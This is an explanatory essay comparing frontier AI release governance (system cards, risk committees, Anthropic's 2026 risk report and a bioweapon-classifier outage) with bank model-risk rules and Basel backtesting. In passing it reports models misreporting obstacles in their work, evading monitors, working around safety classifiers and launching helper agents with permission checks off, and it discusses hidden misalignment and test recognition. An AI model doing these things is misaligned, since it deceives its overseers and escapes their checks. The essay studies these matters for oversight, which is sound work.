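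| Missing | How awareness of tests changes behaviour; what result would cross CB-2 | The experts' specific findings on biological threats; a threshold for the laboratory simulation |

Both cards report plenty of unfavorable findings. OpenAI's overview reports that the new models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work, and that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. Much of what the cards leave out concerns the causes of such behavior. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section for 5.2. Most readers can decide whether to rely on a model without these facts, but a developer needs them to work out why the model misbehaves.

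### How test evidence wears out

Good tests lose their value as models improve. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, was once a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them. If 6% of the problems reject every correct answer, a perfect programmer who hasn't seen the answers scores 94%, and a model that scores 96% has probably memorised some of them. Anthropic's September card instead reports results on a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

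One remedy is to use answers that have never been public, so no model could have read them. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. But 21 results are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the model judged 70% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about ±20 percentage points.

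A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. On Anthropic's test of whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. A saturated test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, so developers then need a harder test. Until they have one, the verdict is largely a matter of judgement.

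Short test periods miss rare behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers, and sometimes starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. At that rate, 1,000 tests would have at most a 10% chance of including one. Internal use is therefore a valuable test, although by then the model is already doing real work.

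Outside testers have less time and less access than developers. The evaluator METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, based on API access and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In a later, broader assessment with much more internal information, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted the model as crossing its threshold for automated research. The September observations could hardly have settled that dispute, because they concerned what the model could do on set tasks rather than how much faster the company was working.

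METR had also tested an early snapshot, called "Model 3 Early" in its later assessment, 47 days before the release. Developers keep changing a model during this time, partly to fix problems the tests found, so early results may no longer apply to the released model. The results in Anthropic's September card came from final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Developers have both the early and final snapshots, so they can repeat the most important tests and see what has changed. An outside tester can do that only if the company grants access again.

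## What an internal risk committee needs to approve a release

A risk committee can approve a release, attach conditions, ask for more tests or refuse, but it can't repair the model. The developers' results show what the model did. The committee also needs to know how much risk the company is willing to take and the downsides of a delay, neither of which tests can measure.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

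The committee takes a different form at each company. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its safety framework, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Google DeepMind has several councils. The table follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's 2025 wording as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025).

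| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk report, with comments from staff and any from outsiders | Response plan, once a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The company's experts, who draft the report | Nobody named in the approval rule |
| Who decides | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more of three councils |
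| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Trust must approve some decisions, but hear about most of them afterwards | Nobody named in the approval rule |

OpenAI's Capabilities Report shows whether a model has reached a threshold. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and any notable weaknesses in the evidence. These reports are a good basis for a decision, but the group that reads them has little power. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair, can reject its advice, and can decide without it, because the framework doesn't let it "filibuster". OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group may therefore have weighed safety against delay before the CEO sees its advice, and the CEO can't tell how unless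 the group explains its reasoning.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes in an update, but confirmed that separate leaders cover separate risks and report to its head of safety. Somebody has to combine their findings, because risks can interact. According to the 2025 framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

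At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. They then send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval is sensible because if every company made this argument, none would stop. Since April, Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, so the Trust depends much less than before on documents from the people whose decision it is judging.

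Under Google DeepMind's rule, the response plan goes for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell from this wording which council must agree, or whether one council's refusal would block the plan.

### What a test report leaves out

A committee needs a stated risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept, expressed as a severity of harm and a probability. For the model that could help someone break into a town's water supply, the limit might be a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a real break-in. Hired testers got past that model's filter in 6 of 400 attempts. At that rate, a customer who makes fifty attempts has a 53% chance of getting past the filter at least once. If five customers try this each year, and 1% of those who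 get past the filter go on to succeed, the yearly risk is about 2.6% (5 × 0.53 × 0.01), or 26 times the limit. Closing an account after three attempts would cut each customer's chance from 53% to 4.4%, but the yearly risk would still be 0.22%, more than double the limit.

The committee should refuse a release on those terms. It could not have worked that out from the test report alone, because the tests measured only the filter's failure rate. The other figures are guesses, but writing them down allows people to challenge them.

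Companies rarely state a tolerance of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

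The researchers also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. So a company could fix most of its unclear decision rights by copying its competitors, but none of them has a good risk tolerance to copy. The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment rather than how good the commitment is, and a company may do more in practice than it has written down. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

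That rewrite arguably moved Anthropic further from a fixed risk tolerance. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI recounts. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and won't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the new policy leaves the people approving a release without a level of risk at which they must reject it.

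OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the definition doesn't include a probability. Under its framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that level requires. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite after concluding that Astra might already have done so. It confirmed the "Critical" designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A company that sets its standard when it already has a valuable model has a strong reason to choose a standard the model can meet.

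A committee also needs the strongest case against release, written by someone who did not write the main report. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent. An internal Stress-Testing Team and METR reviewed the draft with access to all the redacted text, and their reviews led to further edits. Banks call this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and expect the critics to have enough standing to force changes.

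The people who decide on a release should be told about any disagreement over it. Anthropic passes staff comments to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Trust. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, but the chair makes any final decision for the group, and the decision rules don't provide for sending a minority view to the CEO. If seven members were satisfied with a model's biology results and the only two biologists were not, telling the CEO that "the group recommends release" would be accurate but would leave out the most important fact, which is that neither biologist was satisfied.

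A committee can compare the cost of delaying a release with the damage that more testing would be expected to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has an undiscovered flaw that would cause $5 billion of damage, and that four more weeks of testing would have a 70% chance of finding it. Waiting is then worth $70 million (0.02 × 0.7 × $5 billion). If the delay would cost the company and its customers $40 million, the committee should wait. However, most of the damage might fall on people who have no connection with the company. If the company expects to pay only a fifth of it, waiting is worth just $14 million to the company itself, and its executives will be inclined to release. A committee should therefore ask who gets the benefits of a release and who bears the risks.

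An approval should come with conditions for reversing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal duties in California and the EU, commits the company to a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". For the water-supply model, one condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way past the filter. This is probably the most useful item in any of these frameworks, because it obliges the committee to say in advance what would prove it wrong. Listing such conditions helps only if the company can still act when one is met. A company can shut down an app but can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so approving a download requires stronger evidence at the start.

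### The August 2026 Risk Report as a decision document

Anthropic's second risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and has 186 pages. It assesses the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Misalignment gets the most formal argument, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out. Anthropic divides it into eight claims:

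1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations.
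6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This is much more useful to a decision-maker than a set of scores, because they can question each step separately. The safeguards are least certain to work in Claim 6, so the case depends heavily on Claim 3, that the problem doesn't exist. Four bodies of evidence support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". The overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four supports on its own.

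Combining the four bodies of evidence is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose a committee member starts with a 10% suspicion of hidden misalignment, and each body of evidence halves the odds. If all four are independent, the suspicion falls to 0.7%. If they all depend on one shared assumption, such as that models rarely recognise tests, the odds may only halve once, which leaves 5.3%, nearly eight times as much. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A committee should therefore ask which of the four would still hold if they do.

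Claim 5 includes the finding that catastrophic harm from outside customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic. If so, the decision to let staff use a model matters more for this risk than the decision to release it. The report has a section on the review before internal deployment, and the report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic has no plans to ship. For such a model, that review is the main chance to reject it. Anthropic's framework also requires risk reports to assess whether decisions to deploy models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

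OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence because the best tests had become saturated. The approval procedure doesn't specify what follows from a rating of "very low" or "low", so a committee can see that misalignment risk has grown but not how close it is to a level that would stop a release.

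The committee also has to check whether the standard has changed. Anthropic revised its framework four times between the two reports, changing its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. The August report lists these changes near the front, along with changes in how Anthropic governs and reviews the reports. Near the end of its misalignment argument, the report includes a review of the assessment by Claude. A model's review is questionable evidence of its own trustworthiness, although it may still catch errors of logic.

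### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The most serious finding in the August report was that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, though everyone had assumed they were on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites the report's figures of roughly 50,000 people with this access and about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often by methods that could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's own threat model. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the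 record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model, which left 62. That number is small, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, although the risk is still no higher than "low". The downgrade would have been right even if the search had found nothing, because the February verdict relied on a barrier that was missing for a large group of people.

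The reviewers who approved the February report needed a list of every route by which people reach the models, with the number of exchanges on each route and the number that the classifiers had checked. The list would have shown one route with millions of exchanges and no checks. The classifiers presumably worked wherever they ran, so every test of them could have been accurate, and better test results would not have helped the reviewers.

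They could also have treated the absence of flags as a warning sign. If the classifiers wrongly flagged just one harmless exchange in 100,000, then 133 million exchanges should have produced about 1,300 false alarms. A platform with no flags at all is far more likely to have broken classifiers than users who never break the rules. A simpler check would have been to send one obviously forbidden request through each route and see whether it was blocked.

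Outside reviewers had little chance of noticing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered automated research rather than biology, although Anthropic supplied redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal August report alone. Readers can find gaps in a report's argument, but they usually have to accept its statements about what is switched on.

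In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed, some of it alarming, and says the company did not have to disclose it. Anthropic's framework does call for risk reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described earlier, but Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy. It can also report only the departures it has found, and finding this one took eleven months.

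### The case for internal audit

Many large companies have internal audit teams to find problems like this one. These teams check whether the company's risk management works as management believes it does, and they report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they check. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed such teams for AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, which he first circulated in 2023. He starts from a common model of corporate governance with three lines of responsibility, in which the teams that do the work manage its risks, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors give the board an independent view of both.

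Schuett argues that internal auditors could help AI companies by finding risk practices that don't work, giving the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. He considers these benefits especially valuable for frontier AI because dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed, and because a company may be unable to prevent harm once a model is released. He accepts that internal audit might not be enough, but thinks companies should adopt established practices before inventing new ones. Few seem to have followed this advice. Seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% on involving internal audit.

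Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its framework and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved the February report on time without checking whether the classifiers were on. An internal auditor with access to the company's systems could have checked this in any week of those eleven months.

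Auditors employed by the company share its incentives. They may own its shares and hope for promotion, and a finding that delays a release will make them unpopular with colleagues. Anthropic's rules bar external reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and most employees would fail both tests. Having internal auditors report to the board helps, particularly if the board also sets their pay and decides whether to dismiss them, but directors also want the company to succeed.

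How much the objection matters depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor who is wrong about whether a classifier ran on a given platform risks being found out when someone else checks the same logs. But whether a "somewhat likely" safeguard is good enough to justify a release is a matter of judgement, and an auditor can favour the company for years without anyone being able to prove it. An internal audit team would therefore be most valuable for checking the factual assumptions in a risk report. Someone also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a board has good reason to want that person's income not to depend on the answer.

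## How banks document models for validators, supervisors and markets

A large bank uses models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate how much its traders could lose. The employees who check those models work for the company that profits from them, a problem banks had long before AI companies did. Regulators responded by dividing the evidence, so that a model's developers, its validators, the bank's internal auditors and the government's supervisors each read something different about it, and investors see a short public extract.

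The main US guidance dated from 2011, and bankers knew it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which leaves out most of the harms people fear from frontier AI.

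### One model's path through a bank

Suppose a bank's trading desk uses a model each morning to estimate its "value-at-risk", the loss that the desk should exceed on only one day in 100. Today's estimate is $20 million.

The developers start their file with the model's purpose. They then record where the price data came from, why they used the last three years of it, which other methods they tried, and how the model performed on data they had not used to build it. The traders also contribute, since they may notice a result that makes no sense.

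Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. If a model is built on only the last three years of data and those years were calm, the data include no crash, and a validator can see this from the documentation without running the model. For models whose theory is hard to examine, the agencies accept substitutes such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. Validators then analyze outcomes by comparing the model's estimates with what happened. Monitoring continues after approval because the model's use can change. If a desk starts trading options, for example, the model must predict something different, and the old test results no longer cover it.

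Banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent business need can use the model before validation is finished, but it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company does something similar when it releases a model to a few vetted customers while tests continue.

All this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can "effect appropriate changes". They need the expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. The 2011 guidance called much the same qualities competence, incentives and influence. A validator who notices the missing crash has the competence. She has the right incentives if her bonus doesn't depend on the desk's profits, and she has influence if the bank will hold the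 model back until someone answers her.

By this definition, the reviewers at frontier AI companies mostly lack standing, because neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor an outside reviewer such as METR can delay a release.

Internal auditors generally check the bank's procedures rather than repeat the validators' work. They can use the model inventory, a list of the models the bank is using or developing. An auditor might pick twenty models from the list and ask for each one's validation report, then look for models in use that are missing from the list. A similar inventory could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

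| Reader | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Data, code, rejected versions | What to build or repair |
| Validators | The developers' file and their own tests | Whether the model suits its stated use |
| Internal auditors | Inventory, validation reports, policies | Whether the bank's checks work |
| Supervisors | Any of the above, plus the bank's trading results | Whether to demand changes or more capital |
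| Investors and trading partners | Published tables | Whether to lend to the bank, and at what price |

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 is much less demanding than the 2011 guidance it replaced. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The agencies now state that the new guidance has no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe or unsound practices. So if a bank never validated its value-at-risk model, an examiner must now show that this led to such practices, whereas before the missing validation was usually enough for criticism.

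The agencies also expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They now let the timing of validation vary. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year, and validators were expected to have no stake in the outcome. Under SR 26-2, effective challenge should still be independent, but the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff.

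The change to documentation is the most relevant to frontier AI. Under SR 11-7, documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its most important assumptions. SR 26-2 calls only for "adequate" documentation, and the example uses it gives are keeping operations running and tracking recommendations and repairs. Documentation can serve both uses and still be clear only to the people who wrote it. The older standard is the better one for AI companies to copy, because auditors and regulators are unfamiliar with the models they review.

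SR 26-2 directs banks to put their effort into the models that matter most, judged by what a model is for and how much business depends on it. There is a reasonable case for this new approach, since validating harmless models leaves less time for dangerous ones and, as Davis Polk notes, many people in banking thought the 2011 guidance too prescriptive. The weakness is that each bank judges its own models. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

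Banks also buy models from outside vendors, who may refuse to share the code, data or method. SR 26-2 doesn't excuse a bank from validating such a model. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document and justify the changes. Good practice is also to learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing the model's estimates with outcomes. That comparison is sensible for a credit score, because the bank can see which borrowers default. It is much harder for a general-purpose model that both drafts letters and writes software. The agencies may issue more guidance, covering outside suppliers in general, which like SR 26-2 would not be binding. *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they are taking comments on the proposal until 16 December.

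### The missing request for information

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving", and a bank's own governance should determine the controls on them. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. A bank therefore has official guidance on validating a simple statistical formula that predicts defaults, but not on validating a frontier model that reads loan applications.

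In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that the OCC repeated the promise in May. More than seven months after the original promise, the request had apparently not appeared. It is not among the OCC's 2026 bulletins up to 2 December or its news releases up to 18 November.

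By June, bank examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. Pape (2026) describes these materials in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

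The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, to mean ordinary AI. It suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much it can do without a person, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. Before deployment, a bank might write down what the system is for, who can start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). None of this is compulsory, but it is more practical than validating a frontier model's design, because a bank can limit the model's permissions even if it knows nothing about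 the training data.

### What supervisors see and investors don't

The international rules separate confidential evidence from public evidence more sharply. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has arranged them in three "pillars" since 2004. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under Pillar 2, a bank gives its supervisor a full assessment of its own risks, and the supervisor can challenge the assessment and demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish tables in standard formats, so that investors and trading partners can compare banks and charge the risky ones more.

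One Pillar 3 table shows the bank's predicted default rate for each class of borrower beside the actual rate. A reader who sees a prediction of 1% and an outcome of 2% can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model. System cards rarely include such a comparison. OpenAI's published comparison of its forecasts with real use comes close, although the company chose which behaviours to forecast.

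The supervisor's own conclusions stay secret. Examination reports, letters between the OCC and a bank, and information about enforcement are all non-public, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). A bank can't simply publish a favourable report about itself either. The OCC (2026) argues that supervision depends on candid exchange, which requires confidentiality. In August it proposed letting banks share this information without approval in six situations, including with affiliates and certain service providers. The proposal would also remove the rules' express reference to criminal liability for unauthorised disclosure, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026). The changes are meant to help banks do business, so the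 public would still see very little.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The bank had also responded to a warning from its interest-rate model by changing the model's assumptions. Depositors did not know about the findings and might have left sooner if they had. That risk is one reason supervisors keep findings confidential, but confidentiality also meant that nobody outside the bank and its supervisors could ask why the problems were still open.

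Secrets can leak from supervisors too. In a joint statement in July 2026, US agencies discussed ways to reduce how much highly sensitive information they collect and store during examinations, and committed to telling affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours (OCC, 2026). An AI regulator that holds the details of a working jailbreak would need similar precautions.

### Counting bad days

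Supervisors can also test a value-at-risk model without understanding how it works. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) introduced the test. The supervisor counts the "exceptions" in the last 250 trading days, which are the days on which the bank lost more than the model's 99% estimate. A sound model should have about 2.5 exceptions (250 × 0.01). Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow and ten or more in the red.

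The zones determine how much capital the bank needs against trading losses. In the current rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, the multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 in the red zone. The fifth exception therefore raises the capital requirement by 13%, and the tenth brings the total increase to 33%.

Luck matters a great deal in a sample of this size. If each day is independent, the chance of k exceptions follows the binomial distribution, where p is the true probability of an exception:

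P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Adding up the chances for each zone gives the following results.

| True rate of exceptions | Expected in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the model claims | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A sound model almost never lands in the red zone, so a red result is strong evidence of a fault. A green result is much weaker evidence of soundness, because a model with twice as many bad days as it claims still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. A supervisor who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or this bad would be only 67% sure it is sound after one green year, and 89% sure after three, assuming the years are independent. The yellow zone is ambiguous by design. In *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*,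 its version of the rules, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) encourages a bank with a yellow result to present more information about its model before anyone acts.

Real trading days are less independent than this. Losses cluster in a crisis, so a bank can go from the green zone to the red zone within weeks. The test also doesn't measure the size of a loss. For the bank with a $20 million limit, losses of $21 million and $2 billion each count as one exception.

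### When capital depended on the model

The Basel rules gave banks a reason to want low risk estimates. A bank could use an approved internal model to calculate its own capital requirement, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it needed.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks after 2007, when they moved to internal models one portfolio at a time. It compares loans under the new system with loans whose capital charge did not depend on the bank's own estimate. The internal models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often, though they required less capital. But the banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

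The Basel rules include a "use test" that should have prevented this. Under the BIS definition, a bank must itself use the estimates behind its capital requirement, so a bank that deceives its supervisor would also mislead its own loan officers. The German interest rates suggest that the officers had other ways of judging risk. A similar test for AI companies would be whether executives rely on a published safety estimate in their own decisions, such as how much access to give the model inside the company.

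Trading models show a related pattern. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined how often large banks' losses exceeded their own value-at-risk figures. An accurate 99% model should produce about 0.6 of these exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. When a bank's equity capital fell, its exceptions rose substantially in the following quarter, especially during periods of stress across the financial system, when supervisors most needed accurate figures. Bad luck could explain some of this, since turbulent markets both reduce capital and cause exceptions at banks that report honestly. The study therefore also used a jump in the Basel penalties, which changes what a bank can gain from underreporting, and the results again suggested that banks were responding deliberately.

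JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows how this can happen inside one bank. Its Chief Investment Office had exceeded a value-at-risk limit and was under pressure to reduce the capital that its positions required. In late January, a new model cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's investigation found that staff filled in the model's spreadsheets by hand and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 40% of the average (5) but 20% of the sum (10), so the error halved the measured volatility.

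JPMorgan had the model review group that the guidance called for, but the group lacked the standing to delay the desk. The investigation found some evidence that pressure to finish quickly made the group more willing to overlook these flaws. In April the bank reported that the office's value-at-risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The trades eventually lost about $6 billion.

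Banks sometimes overstate their risk. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found only two exceptions, or days when losses exceeded the bank's estimate, in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. About 74 would have been normal. These banks were apparently more worried about exceptions than about the cost of extra capital. The bias in a company's estimates thus depends on what it stands to gain or lose at the time. An AI company with a nearly finished model and a competitor about to release one is under pressure to underestimate its risk.

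### What frontier AI can borrow

Back-testing can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk directly. The water-supply model described earlier has a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year and an estimated risk of 2.6%. A year without an attack is 99.9% likely if the model meets the limit and 97.4% likely if its risk is as estimated. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so an uneventful year gives a supervisor almost no evidence that the model meets the limit. It would take about 116 such years, far longer than the model would be in use, to provide evidence as strong as one favourable report from the careful tester described earlier, whose ratio was 19.

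Smaller failures are common enough to count. Suppose a developer claims that at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 exchanges gets past its filter. If that is true, an auditor who checks 250,000 exchanges should expect at most 2.5 such answers. The Basel test has the same expected number, so the auditor can use almost the same zones. OpenAI's forecast for "calculator hacking" would have clearly failed this test, since it implied about four cases in 250,000 answers, while the real rate would have produced 88.

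A bank's losses appear in its accounts whether or not its model predicted them, but when a dangerous answer gets past a filter, the filter doesn't record a failure, so someone has to find the answer by other means. A company that looks less carefully will therefore report fewer exceptions. Before an AI regulator can use the Basel zones, it needs someone other than the team that built the filter to count the failures. It also needs a reason to think that ordinary failures help predict catastrophic ones, which is plausible for a leaky filter but doubtful for a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

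The penalties are harder to transfer to frontier developers. Supervisors penalize a bank in the yellow zone by raising its capital requirement, so the penalty can grow with the evidence. Frontier developers have no equivalent requirement, but a regulator or a company could set similar steps in advance, such as an outside review after five failures and restricted access after ten.

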